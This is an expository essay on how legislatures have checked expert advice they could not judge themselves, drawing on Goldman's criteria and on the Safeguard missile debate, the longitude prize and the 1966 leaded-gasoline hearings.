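# How nonexpert legislatures have checked technical advice they could not judge for themselves

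## What a legislature can and cannot check

Legislators are often *lay decision-makers*, people who must decide technical questions they cannot judge for themselves, such as whether a weapon will work or how likely a reactor is to fail. They take advice from people who can judge, many of whom are *interested experts*, who gain or lose depending on what the legislators believe. These include the company that would build the weapon, the agency that would run it and, less obviously, the scientist who has spent ten years arguing against it. Over three centuries, legislatures have tried to check such advice with prizes, hearings, second studies and auditors of their own, and some of these checks worked much better than others.

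In the spring of 1969 the US Senate was considering Safeguard, an antiballistic missile (ABM) system. President Nixon wanted its interceptor missiles to protect the silos of the Minuteman, the country's main land-based nuclear missile. The argument for Safeguard depended on how many Minutemen would survive a Soviet surprise attack in the mid-1970s. *Can Investigations Improve Scientific Advice?* (Doty, 1972) reports two estimates: about 5 percent from Albert Wohlstetter, a logician turned nuclear strategist, and about 25 percent from George Rathjens, a former head of weapons evaluation for the government. In May the Pentagon's head of research, John Foster, said that possibly "fewer than 100" of more than 1,000 would survive, according to *Effect Of Nuclear Attack Estimated* (1969), a report in the New Zealand newspaper The Press. Senators had no obvious way to tell which of these men was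 wrong, if any was, and the dispute over that continued for years after the Senate voted.

Hindsight did not help either, because no Soviet attack came in 1975 and nobody learned how many missiles would have survived one. Someone who hires a bad mechanic finds out when the car won't start, but a legislature that takes bad advice about a rare accident, or about a war that deterrence may have prevented, may never find out.

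### Four faults in advice

Advice can mislead in at least four ways, and they call for different remedies.

*Honest error* is the simplest problem with expert advice. The expert has misread a chart or left out a factor, and would correct the mistake if shown it. A competent person who repeats the work will usually find it.

*Overconfidence* is harder to catch because every step of the work may be correct, yet the expert gives one number where the evidence supports only a wide range. Douglas Brooks, an operations analyst whose letter appears in *Reactions to the Guidelines for the Practice of Operations Research* (1972), thought it virtually impossible to predict precisely how hypothetical weapons would perform years ahead. If he was right, all three Minuteman figures should have had much wider margins of error than a senator would have inferred from them. To catch this, someone has to vary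 the assumptions and see how much the answer changes, rather than just repeat the calculation.

An expert with a *bias* from interest or loyalty can still be entirely sincere. In 1959 the Secretary of Defense gave the army responsibility for missile defense. According to Doty, this was the army's only foothold in the new field of space, and many talented officers committed themselves to the mission. They could have argued for it without lying, because people who have given years to a project tend to find the arguments for it good.

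Deliberate deception does happen, though. In April 1970 Lee DuBridge, Nixon's science adviser, wrote to Representative Henry Reuss that it would be unfortunate to leave the impression that a confidential review of the supersonic transport, a planned airliner, was highly critical. In *Advice and Dissent*, their book on government science advice, Primack and von Hippel conclude that the letter was evidently meant to deceive Reuss about what the reviewers had found. They also give a case in which every word was true. When Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara announced a light missile defense against China in 1967, he named seven eminent advisers who had all opposed a heavy defense against the Soviet Union, but he didn't mention that all but one of them had opposed the light system too.

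Outsiders often cannot tell which fault is behind a mistaken claim. According to leaks from the Defense Department in the mid-1960s, the Soviet Union was building a second missile defense system, larger than the one around Moscow. The larger system turned out to be for shooting down aircraft. Analysts may have misread the intelligence, or read it correctly but stated it too firmly, or believed the claim readily because their own services wanted a missile defense. A legislator in 1967 would have heard the same claim in each case.

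### Goldman's five sources of evidence

In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) asks whether a novice can have good reason to believe one of two people who both claim expertise but contradict each other. The novice has no opinions in the field worth relying on and no time to form any before choosing. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that might supply such a reason: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, credentials and other third-party ratings, interests and biases, and track records.

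**Arguments.** Goldman calls an expert's statement *esoteric* if an outsider cannot tell whether it is true, and *exoteric* if the outsider can. Much of what experts say in an argument is esoteric, and the conclusion usually depends on it, so a novice can seldom follow the argument to its end and accept it on the merits. But the novice can judge the experts indirectly. If one answers everything the other raises, and the other keeps failing to answer back, the novice can infer that the first probably knows more. Goldman calls this delicate, because a polished, well-coached witness can appear to have mastered the subject. The inference also requires the two sides to be arguing about the same thing. In 1969 they mostly were not. By Doty's account, supporters of Safeguard argued that the Minuteman missiles were in danger, while opponents argued that Safeguard would not save them, so each side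 could win its own argument without rebutting the other's.

**Agreement.** Counting heads looks safer, and Goldman shows with a short piece of probability why it may tell the novice almost nothing. Let $H$ be the disputed claim, $X$ the event that a first expert believes it, and $Y$ the event that a second expert believes it too. On learning both, the novice should multiply the odds on $H$ by

$$\frac{P(X \mid H)}{P(X \mid \text{not } H)} \times \frac{P(Y \mid X, H)}{P(Y \mid X, \text{not } H)}$$

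The first fraction is the weight of the first expert's opinion alone, and the second fraction is what the second expert's opinion adds. If the second expert is a disciple who believes whatever the first believes, the top and bottom of the second fraction are both 1, and the second opinion adds nothing. Someone who goes along with the first expert only 40 percent of the time also adds nothing if that rate is the same whether the claim is true or false. The second expert's agreement adds weight only if they would have been less likely to agree had the first been wrong.

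Suppose, for illustration, that each expert endorses 80 percent of true claims and 40 percent of false ones. One endorsement then doubles the odds that a claim is true. Ten endorsements multiply the odds by 1,024 if the experts reached their views independently, but only double them if nine of the experts simply followed the tenth.

The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that a novice who knows of no connection between two experts may presume there is none, and so may give weight to the number of experts on each side after all. Goldman replied that people who work in one field very commonly take their views from the same third party, and that novices have good reason to know it. That seems right, and it applies to the missile debate. The Federation of American Scientists' *Operations Research Society of America (ORSA) Goes Political* (1971), a newsletter article sympathetic to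 the opponents of Safeguard, listed on their side four presidential science advisers, a Nobel laureate, and all of the past decade's chairmen of the President's advisory panel on strategic weapons. These people had spent years in the same advisory circle. A senator could not tell from their names alone whether they agreed because each had tested the others' reasoning, which would add weight, or because they had learned their views from one another, which would not.

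**Credentials.** Earlier experts grant a degree or an appointment to certify that the holder has mastered what they consider fundamental. Goldman therefore treats credentials as a kind of agreement, with the same weakness. If a whole profession is mistaken about its own methods, a diploma is evidence only that its holder learned those methods. Goldman cites the psychologist Robyn Dawes, who attacked the mental health professions for extensive credentialing with little evidence of expertise behind it. In the missile debate, credentials did not help legislators choose between the two sides because both had them.

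**Interests and biases.** Novices can often find out who pays an expert, even when they can check nothing else. Goldman's example is a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs. It found that 38 percent of papers with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavorable conclusions, compared with 5 percent of those with drug company sponsors. The gap does not show whether companies slanted the work or paid mainly for studies of drugs they already expected to do well. Goldman's rule is therefore limited to trusting the expert without a known bias when the rival has one and there is nothing else to go on. The rule does not help when both experts have a stake, or when an entire field shares a bias, such as overstating its results to win funds.

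Senator J. William Fulbright tried this test in 1969. He had told the Secretary of Defense, Melvin Laird, that nearly every witness from outside the Pentagon thought the Safeguard missile defense was not much good. Laird urged him to hear other outside scientists, and Fulbright asked for the names of some who were neither contractors nor employees. Laird sent eight names. Primack and von Hippel report that a Senate subcommittee invited four of the eight, and one declined because his opinions "would be dangerously unqualified." The other three testified in favor of Safeguard without trying to rebut the technical objections to it. One was an associate director of a government weapons laboratory, and another sat on the Pentagon's own science board. Fulbright learned that the Pentagon could not readily produce a disinterested scientist to defend the system on technical grounds, but this did not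 show that the objections were sound. Few people without government ties could have known enough to testify, and the objectors had such ties as well. Doty judged that by 1969 no expert on the subject was neutral.

Goldman thinks an expert's track record may be the best of the five kinds of evidence. Novices can use it even if they could not judge the expert's claims when they were made, because a statement can change from esoteric, meaning that only experts can judge it, to exoteric, meaning that anyone can. Only an astronomer can say today whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given date in 2130, but on that day anyone there can look up and check. A novice can conclude, without learning any astronomy, that a person who keeps getting such predictions right must know something. The record also gives the novice some reason to trust people the expert has trained. The method requires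 past predictions whose outcomes are now known. Forecasters of nuclear war had none, and Goldman grants that a juror listening to rival witnesses has no chance to look up their records.

His own summary is "decidedly mixed," and the five tests also take some expertise to apply well. Seeing whether a reply really answered an objection, or whether two research groups are independent, takes knowledge of the field. The tests can still give a novice reason to favor one expert over another, but a novice who feels sure of having applied them correctly is probably overconfident too.

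### What a legislature can do that a novice cannot

Goldman's novice has to make do with whatever evidence turns up. A legislature can go and get more.

A legislature can compel people to testify and to hand over documents. This power matters most when a claim rests on a source that laypeople can read. Foster, the Pentagon's head of research, cited a report by an expert committee as saying that the Safeguard equipment would do what the Defense Department wanted. The physicist Sidney Drell, a member of that committee, objected that Foster's remarks implied recommendations the committee had never made. Someone who knew nothing about radar could settle this by comparing Foster's words with the report. Such a *support check* tests whether the cited evidence backs a claim, without deciding whether the claim is true. Private groups are much worse placed to do one. When a professional society examined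 the 1969 testimony, it had no subpoena power, and the main critics of Safeguard declined to take part, as the Federation of American Scientists recorded. Congress does not always get the documents either. DuBridge told Reuss that the airliner review would stay secret because the President had commissioned it.

A legislature that controls its witnesses can also set up an *adversarial procedure*, in which experts with opposing positions answer each other before a third party. And it can pay for a second study. Congress did something close to this in 1832, when it asked a panel of the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia to find out why steamboat boilers kept exploding. The panel reported in 1836, and on its advice Congress created what became the first federal regulatory agency, according to The New Atlantis' *Science and Congress*. If the legislature commissions the second study from critics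 of the first, the result is a *counter-study*.

A legislature can make payment depend on results, as the British Parliament did in 1714 for a method of finding longitude at sea. In an *outcome test* like this, both sides agree beforehand on a result that a layperson can observe, and the legislature judges the advice by that result. In Goldman's terms, this deliberately turns an esoteric question into an exoteric one. Waiting can have a similar effect, since some claims become checkable over time. But waiting is risky when the danger is real, and legislators know who will be blamed for it. In 1967 the Senate Appropriations Committee publicly told President Johnson that his administration would be responsible for any further delay in building a missile defense.

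Finally, a legislature can hire permanent staff who learn the subject and are still there the next time it comes up.

A legislature may also leave these powers unused. In 1968 the Senate Armed Services Committee held hearings on missile defense without any witnesses against the administration's proposals. Primack and von Hippel describe this as the committee's usual practice at the time. Two years earlier, the Senate had voted $167.9 million for the missile defense system, money that the administration had not requested and did not spend. Lay decision-makers can also have a stake in the answer, and some do not want their advice checked.

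### Why Congress wanted advisers of its own

Congress has always had plenty of advice, but much of it comes from lobbyists. *Rebuilding a Technology Assessment Office in Congress* (Graves 2018) compares them to defense attorneys, who know the subject but whose job is to argue one side. Graves, writing from a think tank, adds that think tanks have agendas too. Few members of Congress have the training to evaluate all this advice. Senator Ron Johnson once said, "Most of us are Gilligan. There aren't a whole lot of professors," referring to the bumbling sailor and the scientist in the television comedy *Gilligan's Island*.

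In the 1960s, the advice that worried members of Congress most came from the executive branch. The President had scientists in every agency and a science advisory committee in the White House, and Congress largely had to take their word when it voted on their proposals. The Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* (2020) collects members' complaints. Representative George Miller, who chaired the House science committee, admitted in 1963 that members had to take a great deal on faith. The same year, Senator Edward Bartlett described committees that relied on "the very scientists who will spend the money" if Congress approved a program. By 1972, members of both parties were saying that the agencies outmatched them.

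Congress wanted better information, but it was also competing with the executive for power. The New Atlantis traces the final push for Congress to have its own experts to mistrust of the executive, after the Johnson administration had repeatedly misled Congress about the war in Vietnam. It notes that members wanted them partly to win more of their fights with the President. An adviser hired for that purpose is independent of the White House but may not be independent of the committee chairman who asked for the study.

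Three bodies did most of this work for Congress:

- The **Congressional Research Service (CRS)** is the research staff of Congress, housed in the Library of Congress.
- The **Government Accountability Office (GAO)**, called the General Accounting Office until 2004, is the auditor that works for Congress.
- The **Office of Technology Assessment (OTA)** was an agency that Congress created in 1972 to write *technology assessments*, studies of what a technology can do, its likely effects and the policy options, under a board drawn equally from both parties. Congress stopped funding it in 1995 but never repealed the law that set it up.

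Legislatures have used all of these powers on advice they could not judge, with very uneven results. Five questions make it possible to compare one attempt with another:

- **Who held the data?** If only the interested expert has them, a second study may simply repeat the first one's mistakes.
- **What did the checkers test?** They may have tested the claim itself, the support for it, or a result that anyone could see.
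- **Who did the checking?** Their competence matters, and so does what they stood to gain.
- **What did the check expose?** It may have turned up an error, overconfidence, a bias or a deception, or nothing at all.
- **What changed?** Legislators can vote the same way after learning that their advice was bad, and when they do change course it is often for some other reason.

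## The longitude prize: Parliament pays only for results

In 1714, the British Parliament set up its outcome test for a problem that people across Europe had worked on for more than a century. Sailors could find their latitude, or position north and south, but out of sight of land they had no reliable way to find their longitude, or position east and west. The clockmaker John Harrison explained how to find longitude from time in *Remarks on a Pamphlet Lately published by the Rev. Mr. Maskelyne*, a 1767 polemic, for general readers. The Earth turns 360 degrees in 24 hours, so noon comes four minutes later for every degree a ship sails west. A navigator can get local time from the sun and, if the time at the home port is also known, work out the longitude from the difference. If noon on the ship falls at 2 p.m. home time, the ship is 30 degrees west of home.

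The hard part was knowing the time at home from the middle of an ocean.

### What Parliament heard in 1714

In 1713 William Whiston and Humphry Ditton began a public campaign for a parliamentary reward, with a scheme of their own in mind. Lightships would fire shells set to burst 6,440 feet up, and a passing crew would time the gap between flash and bang to work out its distance from the nearest lightship. According to *The History of the Chronometer*, they stated that the North Atlantic was nowhere deeper than 300 fathoms, or 1,800 feet, when most of it is several times deeper. *Finding latitude in longitude* (Baker 2014) adds that they seem to have been the first to blame poor knowledge of longitude for the wrecks that killed thousands of Sir Cloudesley Shovell's men in 1707, and that they were wrong about this too. Whiston and Ditton were experts with a stake in the reward, and few members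 of Parliament could have spotted their errors.

A committee of the House of Commons also heard from Isaac Newton, the president of the Royal Society. His written statement, which Sea History (2015) quotes, went through the main methods and found an obstacle to each:

- **A watch** could carry the home port's time on board. But a ship's motion, heat and cold, and differences in gravity would all disturb it, and "such a watch hath not yet been made."
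- **Jupiter's moons** pass into the planet's shadow at times that astronomers can predict, so they work as a clock in the sky. Seeing them took a telescope too long to hold steady on a moving deck.
- **The Moon** shifts against the stars quickly enough to serve as a clock hand, if a navigator has tables predicting where it will be. Astronomers could not yet predict its motion exactly enough.

Newton's advice was good, but it didn't tell members which method to back. Someone would have to overcome one of the obstacles first, and neither Newton nor the members knew who that would be.

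MacTutor's *English attack on the Longitude Problem* describes how Charles II appointed a committee in the 1670s to examine a longitude proposal. Parliament could have done the same with the lightships, but instead it offered money to anyone whose method worked. *The Board of Longitude* (2025) traces the rewards to the "self-interested lobbying of two projectors," meaning promoters of schemes, which led to a law that opened the reward to everyone. This removed much of the danger in listening to Whiston and Ditton. Parliament did not need to know how deep the Atlantic was, because a scheme that depended on a shallow ocean would never earn the reward.

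### The terms of the Act

Royal Museums Greenwich's *Longitude Act 3* reproduces the reward clause, which set three levels of payment by accuracy. Each level also implies a standard for a clock. One degree of longitude equals four minutes of time, so a clock used to find longitude to within half a degree can be wrong by at most two minutes. Over a voyage to the West Indies, which took about six weeks, that allows an error of just under three seconds a day.

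| Reward | Largest error | Same error in clock time | Drift allowed over 42 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| £10,000 | 1 degree (60 geographical miles) | 4 minutes | 5.7 seconds a day |
| £15,000 | 2/3 degree (40 miles) | 2 minutes 40 seconds | 3.8 seconds a day |
| £20,000 | 1/2 degree (30 miles) | 2 minutes | 2.9 seconds a day |

A clock could gain or lose more than this and still pass if it did so steadily. A navigator who knows that a clock gains ten seconds every day can subtract them, but cannot correct for unpredictable drift.

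Baker sets out the rest of the terms. The Act appointed 24 commissioners, some by name and some by office. If five of them thought a proposal promising, they could have the navy spend up to £2,000 on trials. A majority would then decide whether the method was "Practicable, and to what Degree of Exactness." Half the reward was due when the commissioners agreed that the method would protect ships within 80 miles of shore, and the other half when a ship had used it successfully on a voyage to the West Indies. They could also give smaller sums for methods that missed the targets but were still useful.

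The Act therefore contained two tests. The voyage tested results, but the commissioners had to judge whether a method was "practicable", a term Parliament did not define. This caused little trouble for decades because nobody came close to winning. No joint meeting of the commissioners before 1737 has been confirmed.

### Harrison's watch at sea

Harrison, a carpenter who had taught himself clockmaking, came to London for support and went to Edmond Halley, the Astronomer Royal and one of the commissioners. Halley was one of England's leading astronomers but not an expert in clocks. According to Royal Museums Greenwich's *Who was John Harrison?*, he felt unable to judge the work and sent Harrison to a clockmaker, George Graham.

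In 1736 Harrison took his first sea clock to Lisbon and back. On the way home he correctly told the officers that they had mistaken one headland for another and were 60 miles off course. The commissioners agreed to pay him £500 to build a better clock. But History Today's *Longitude* describes documents suggesting that the clock had reached Lisbon with an error far larger than any the Act allowed, and that nobody reported it at the time. Harrison, like his later opponents, had a stake in what the commissioners believed.

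These early payments also complicate the idea that Parliament paid only for results. Harrison needed money for decades before he had a result to show, so the commissioners relied largely on the judgment of people who understood clocks to decide whether he was worth supporting.

His fourth timekeeper, a large watch now called H4, went to Jamaica with his son William in 1761. The Linda Hall Library gives its error as five seconds over 80 days, which put Kingston less than two miles from its true position. The top reward allowed an error of up to two minutes.

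The commissioners did not accept this. Their minutes, in the Cambridge Digital Library, record their opinion that the experiments "have not been sufficient to determine the Longitude at sea." They ordered a second voyage and gave Harrison £2,500 for a useful invention. By Harrison's account, they had asked three people to do the calculations, but refused to let him name someone to check them or to give him a copy. The House of Commons obtained the papers three years later. Harrison claimed that two of the calculations proved nothing and the third was in his favor.

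The quarrel arose because measuring the result required astronomical observations that laypeople could not check. To calculate the watch's error when the ship reached Jamaica, someone had to use such observations to establish both the local time and the island's true longitude.

For the second trial, the commissioners sent the astronomer Nevil Maskelyne ahead to Barbados to work out the island's longitude from Jupiter's moons, a method that was practical on land. His observations put Barbados within 8.77 miles of its modern position, according to HPDST's *Second Trial of John Harrison’s H.4 to the West Indies*, which was accurate enough to judge a watch allowed an error of up to 30 miles. William Harrison arrived with the watch in May 1764. In February 1765 the commissioners confirmed that it had met the strictest standard in the Act, but they did not pay the £20,000.

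### One good watch or a method

A bad watch could have passed one trial by luck, because the test measured only the error at the end. A watch that ran fast in the cold and slow in the heat might arrive with its errors cancelled out. Suppose a poor watch is equally likely to finish anywhere from 20 minutes slow to 20 minutes fast. It has a 1 in 10 chance of finishing within the two-minute limit on one voyage and a 1 in 100 chance of doing so on two. Its chance of finishing within five seconds on one voyage is 1 in 240. If the Jamaica figure was even roughly right, luck was already an unlikely explanation, and the Barbados result made it less likely.

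In 1765 Viscount Barrington, who sat among the commissioners as Treasurer of the Navy, had to defend their refusal to pay Harrison in full to the House of Commons. Cambridge Digital Library's *The Barrington Papers* describes the House as skeptical of both the refusal and the commissioners' need for more money. Barrington said the commissioners did not doubt the trial, but wanted to understand how the watch worked and to know that other people could make it.

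Parliament reasonably wanted a watch that others could make, since it was trying to protect the country's shipping, and one watch that only the elderly Harrison could build would protect only one ship. The Act of May 1765 therefore split the money. Harrison would get £10,000 for explaining the watch and handing over his timekeepers, and the remaining £10,000, less earlier payments, once there was proof that others could make similar ones.

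Harrison replied that he had already won, because the 1714 Act had fixed the trial and he had passed it. He asked why Parliament had specified a voyage at all if the commissioners could always add conditions. Before the Barbados trial, he had wanted the instructions to state that success would earn the reward. According to him, Lord Sandwich, who was presiding, called this "mere Tautology." The new Act also failed to settle how many more watches he had to make or how they would be tested, so Parliament was repeating the mistake it had made in 1714 with "practicable."

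Both sides had a good case, and the drafting of the original Act was mostly to blame. Parliament could have required copies in the Act, and even set a maximum price, since a layperson can check both. Adding requirements after someone had passed the test made the commissioners look unfair and gave future inventors a reason to distrust the next offer.

Later events supported the commissioners on the substance. Another watchmaker, Larcum Kendall, did copy H4, and Captain Cook took the copy to the Pacific. But it cost £500, according to the encyclopedia article *Longitude prize*, while Harrison had predicted about £100 apiece within a few years. Marine timekeepers remained expensive and spread slowly until other makers simplified them. Oxford University Press (2017) credits John Arnold and Thomas Earnshaw with this and denies that Harrison was a major contributor to navigation. That seems harsh,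 since he had shown that a portable timekeeper could be accurate enough at sea.

### Whether the judges were biased

Maskelyne became Astronomer Royal in 1765, which made him a commissioner. He was also a leading advocate of finding longitude by the Moon. The historian Rebekah Higgitt notes that he made the observations used to test other people's methods and then sat on the body that judged them, which left him open to criticism. Harrison accused him of having money at stake in the lunar tables. Dava Sobel's 1995 bestseller *Longitude* brought this version of Maskelyne to a wide public, and academic critics have objected to it ever since (Oxford University Press, 2020).

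Some evidence supports Maskelyne. Barrington's papers include a note that commissioners could not win the rewards themselves. The Barbados voyage had also given Maskelyne an excellent opportunity to make the watch fail, but the watch passed. However, Cambridge Digital Library's *Confirmed minutes of the Board of Longitude, 1737-1779* warns that the official minutes often rest on Maskelyne's own notes.

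The worst dispute came in 1766, when the commissioners gave H4 to Maskelyne for ten months of testing at Greenwich. He concluded that it could not be trusted to within one degree of longitude on a six-week voyage. Harrison attacked his arithmetic. Over six weeks in summer, the watch had gained 11 minutes 50 seconds, or 16.9 seconds a day. Uncorrected, that gain would produce an error of almost three degrees, but Harrison said it was steady enough to subtract. He accused Maskelyne of comparing the first six weeks with true time without making this correction.

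His own method also had a weakness. One of the rates he proposed was an average over most of the ten months, which a navigator could not have known on leaving port. A member of Parliament trying to decide between them would have had to understand how to rate a timekeeper, which the Act was supposed to make unnecessary.

Most of the commissioners were no better able than Parliament to judge technical questions. Harrison thought most of them innocent. They were busy officeholders, he wrote, who left a difficult subject to the few scientific members and were too modest to question them. If so, Parliament had delegated the decision to a board whose majority also relied on technical advice it could not judge.

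Harrison eventually bypassed the commissioners and appealed to King George III. In 1773 Parliament granted him £8,750, which brought his total to £23,065 over 36 years. Parliament then rewrote the conditions for the rewards, according to Cambridge Digital Library's *Acts of Parliament and awards*.

The lunar method also worked. In *Chronometers, charts, charisma*, the historian Simon Schaffer (2014) describes how Cook's navigators combined it with the sea clock. They estimated their position from speed and heading for a few days at a time, took a fix with the clock every few weeks, and periodically used the Moon to reset the clock. Schaffer argues that Newton had been right that clocks alone would not be enough. An open reward suited this situation well because Parliament did not have to choose between two methods that sailors would end up using together.

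### What an outcome test needs

The result has to come soon enough to be of use. A trial voyage took weeks, but Parliament could learn nothing from one until there was a watch to send, and the watch did not sail for Jamaica until 47 years after the Act.

Someone must also be able to measure the result without relying on the person being tested. Barbados was a suitable test site because Maskelyne could determine its longitude without Harrison's watch. Similarly, a person can test an AI adviser on questions with known answers. Ideally, the person measuring also has no stake in the result, and the commissioners did badly at ensuring this.

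Paying only for results also requires a trial that can fail without serious loss. If H4 had stopped halfway across the Atlantic, the crew would have navigated as sailors always had, and Parliament would have kept its £20,000. The senators who voted on the Safeguard missile defense in 1969 had no such trial available. Wars sometimes test weapons, but no legislature could start one for that purpose.

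## Leaded gasoline in 1966: when one industry held the data

In June 1966, a subcommittee of the US Senate wanted to know whether lead from car exhaust was harming the public, and it had much less independent help than the longitude commissioners had. Most of the research on how the human body handles lead came from one laboratory in Cincinnati, and the companies that made and sold the lead additive in gasoline paid for it. Robert Kehoe, the physician who had run the laboratory for 35 years, told the senators that there was no reason to be anxious.

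### How the companies came to pay for the research

The additive, tetraethyl lead, prevents engine knock, a kind of faulty combustion. Leaded gasoline went on sale in 1923, and workers in the plants that made the additive soon began to hallucinate, and some died. Needleman (1998), in *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe*, counts 13 to 15 known deaths and more than 300 cases of psychosis. In May 1925 the Surgeon General, head of the US Public Health Service, called a conference of companies, doctors and trade unionists to consider whether the public was in danger too.

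Kehoe, whom General Motors had hired a year earlier to investigate the plants, made the argument that prevailed at the meeting. *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe's Paradigm of "Show Me the Data"* (Nriagu, 1998) recounts that he promised the companies would stop selling leaded gasoline at once if anyone showed that it was an actual hazard. But he said that nobody should discard such a useful product "on the basis of opinion." Touart, a hospital medical director, suggested instead that the companies keep it off the market until someone had shown conclusively that it was not poisonous.

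With good evidence, both rules would lead to the same decision, but in 1925 hardly anyone had measured what exhaust lead did to the public. Without that evidence, Kehoe's rule kept the gasoline on sale, while Touart's would have kept it off the market. The choice of who had the burden of proof therefore largely settled whether the gasoline could be sold. Making that choice meant deciding whether the companies or the public should bear the risk of a mistake. Kehoe's medical training gave him no special authority over that decision, and a legislature could have made it without knowing any toxicology.

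Kehoe's rule also made it important who did the research, because no one could prove a harm without looking for it. The conference asked for a study paid for entirely from public funds, and a committee of seven experts reported in January 1926. They found "no good grounds" for a ban, but warned that wider and longer use might cause chronic disease and wanted the investigation to continue. The Public Health Service did not fund more research. Kehoe had advised that, with no evidence of immediate danger, the industry should pay for any further work.

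According to Nriagu, the industry built and equipped a laboratory for Kehoe at the University of Cincinnati and paid his salary, except for one dollar a year that came from the university. Until 1958 Kehoe was also medical director of the Ethyl Corporation, which sold the additive. He wrote to the university's president that his laboratory was the only source of new information on safe levels of lead. Bridbord and Hanson (2009), in *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation to Remove Lead*, add that the industry could restrict what researchers published. They had drafted that regulation, so they were opponents of the industry as well as witnesses to how it worked.

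Nriagu thinks the companies called for more research mainly to create doubt. The companies' motives are hard to establish, but the arrangement would have favored them even if everyone involved was sincere, because a critic who wanted to meet Kehoe's standard of proof had to rely mostly on Kehoe's data.

### Kehoe's case

Kehoe testified on June 9, 1966, and his case was stronger than this history might suggest. In the transcript, printed in the U.S. Senate's *Air Pollution Abatement* (1966), he described experiments that few laboratories would have attempted. Volunteers saved a duplicate of everything they ate and drank, including cocktails, and collected all their urine and feces, in some cases for more than four years. Kehoe found that an ordinary adult excretes about as much lead as he takes in. He argued that people have always absorbed some lead, because soil, plants and animals all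 contain it, so finding lead in a person proved nothing and only the amount mattered.

He put the threshold at 0.08 milligrams of lead per 100 grams of blood. In his experience, no adult or child had developed lead poisoning below it. He had followed industrial workers for 30 years without detecting any injury in those who stayed within the limits, though he granted that this was not absolute proof. He also called lead poisoning one of the most common occupational diseases in the country, and he wanted regular surveys of the public in case levels rose.

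Still, parts of his testimony should have worried someone with no medical training. He told the senators that there was "no reasonable basis for anxiety" about lead in the air, but he was still running the experiment meant to find out how much lead the public could safely breathe around the clock. For the past two years, that experiment had involved only two men.

His figures also supported his conclusions less well than he suggested. He estimated that the average person absorbed about 0.03 milligrams of lead a day from food and drink and 0.02 to 0.03 from the air, and he concluded that food and drink were the more important source. But by these numbers, air supplied 40 to 50 percent of the total, a large share for a source said to need no urgent attention.

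### What Muskie asked

Senator Edmund Muskie, who chaired the subcommittee, said he was "not a scientific man." He had already heard the Surgeon General, William Stewart, testify that low exposures might cause subtle but serious harm, especially to children and pregnant women. Harriet Hardy, an expert on metal poisoning, had testified earlier that morning. Muskie read their statements to Kehoe and asked him to respond, saying the only way to evaluate the testimony was to put it side by side "so that we can get the clash."

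A layperson in Muskie's position could ask who had paid for Kehoe's work, who else had data, whether Kehoe would name evidence against his own view, and whether he claimed to speak for his whole field. Some of these questions are close to Goldman's five sources of evidence.

Muskie made the least use of the information about funding. Kehoe disclosed both his post at Ethyl and the industry's funding of most of the research, but Muskie did not follow up. Kehoe later remarked that the only question left open was whether he and his staff were "clever enough to be dishonest about this." Muskie replied that he didn't think honesty was involved, only interpretation. His reply was courteous, and an accusation would probably have achieved little, but an honest scientist may still study only what a sponsor wants studied. Muskie could have asked whether Ethyl had ever held back a result, or which experiments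 the laboratory had proposed but never done.

Muskie did better when he asked who else had data. He read out a complaint from a Public Health Service symposium that one small group in one place was doing all the research of this kind. Kehoe agreed that nobody had repeated his intake-and-output experiments. He was sure that a repeat would confirm them, but he argued that doing them again in much the same way would be too expensive. He added that British and Swiss investigators had checked his methods, and that Swiss field surveys had given the same results. That was a reasonable partial answer, though checking a method is not the same as repeating an experiment. Muskie could also note that Kehoe claimed to know the result of a repeat in advance.

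Kehoe named contrary evidence only when pressed. The Surgeon General had worried that a fracture or severe bleeding might suddenly release lead stored in the bones. Kehoe said there was "not the slightest evidence" of this. When Muskie asked why the Surgeon General would raise it, Kehoe mentioned older experiments in which bones had released lead readily, which he thought later work had refuted, and a pediatrician he trusted who believed that it sometimes happened in children. He considered this evidence too fragmentary to trust. Muskie asked if it was also too fragmentary to base a disagreement on, and Kehoe said no. He was again putting the whole burden of proof on the other side, because he needed strong evidence to worry about the danger but not to rule it out.

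The longest argument was about traffic. Kehoe said that lead in Cincinnati's air had not increased in 30 years, despite the extra cars. Muskie kept asking how that was possible. It emerged that the city had cut its coal smoke after the Second World War. Coal smoke contains lead, so a fall in lead from coal could have hidden a rise in lead from cars. Kehoe then suggested that new roads spread the cars out. Muskie compared this to filling a river basin, where the low places fill first but the water eventually reaches the high ones. Kehoe finally agreed that lead in city air would very likely rise with the number of cars, though Muskie had not disputed any of his measurements.

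He also asked whether doctors agreed that lead did no harm below the level that causes poisoning. Kehoe answered that there was no consensus and would not be one for a long time. This was probably the most useful answer of the morning, because the senators could learn from it that they had been hearing one man's view. Needleman's account makes Kehoe sound more certain than he was. When Muskie asked, "But you are certain?", Kehoe first replied, "Not certain about it," and said he was talking about probabilities. Needleman leaves this out and quotes only the boast that followed, that Kehoe had more experience in the field than anyone else alive.

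### Typical and natural lead

Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech), testified about a week later. While measuring the age of the Earth, he had found far more lead in his chemicals, and in soil and ice, than theory predicted. He had built a laboratory with filtered air and purified water to keep lead out. According to Caltech, he estimated in a 1965 paper that Americans carried up to 100 times as much lead as their preindustrial ancestors.

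Kehoe called the usual amount of lead in people "normal." Patterson replied that it was only *typical*, meaning that most people had it. The *natural* amount was what people would have if nobody had ever mined and burned lead. The typical amount might still be harmless, but the fact that most people had it was no evidence of that.

Kehoe had missed the difference partly because of the people he chose for comparison. Needleman describes two groups that Kehoe treated as unexposed. One was workers at a tetraethyl lead plant who did not handle the additive but worked in the same contaminated buildings. The other was villagers outside Mexico City who cooked in and ate from pottery that contained lead. Kehoe found lead in both groups and took this as confirmation that lead was a normal part of the body.

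Suppose the natural level of lead is 1 unit, the comparison group has 100 and the exposed workers have 120. The workers then seem only 20 percent above normal, although both groups have at least 100 times the natural amount. Suppose also that the laboratory's chemicals are contaminated and add 30 units to every sample. A sample from an uncontaminated person will then measure 31, and the researcher will never discover how low the natural level is.

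The same problem affects research on health. If lead slightly harms everyone in a country, comparing its citizens shows only the effect of having more lead than others. Kehoe compared lead workers with men who did similar jobs without lead, but those men also had lead in their bodies, in typical amounts.

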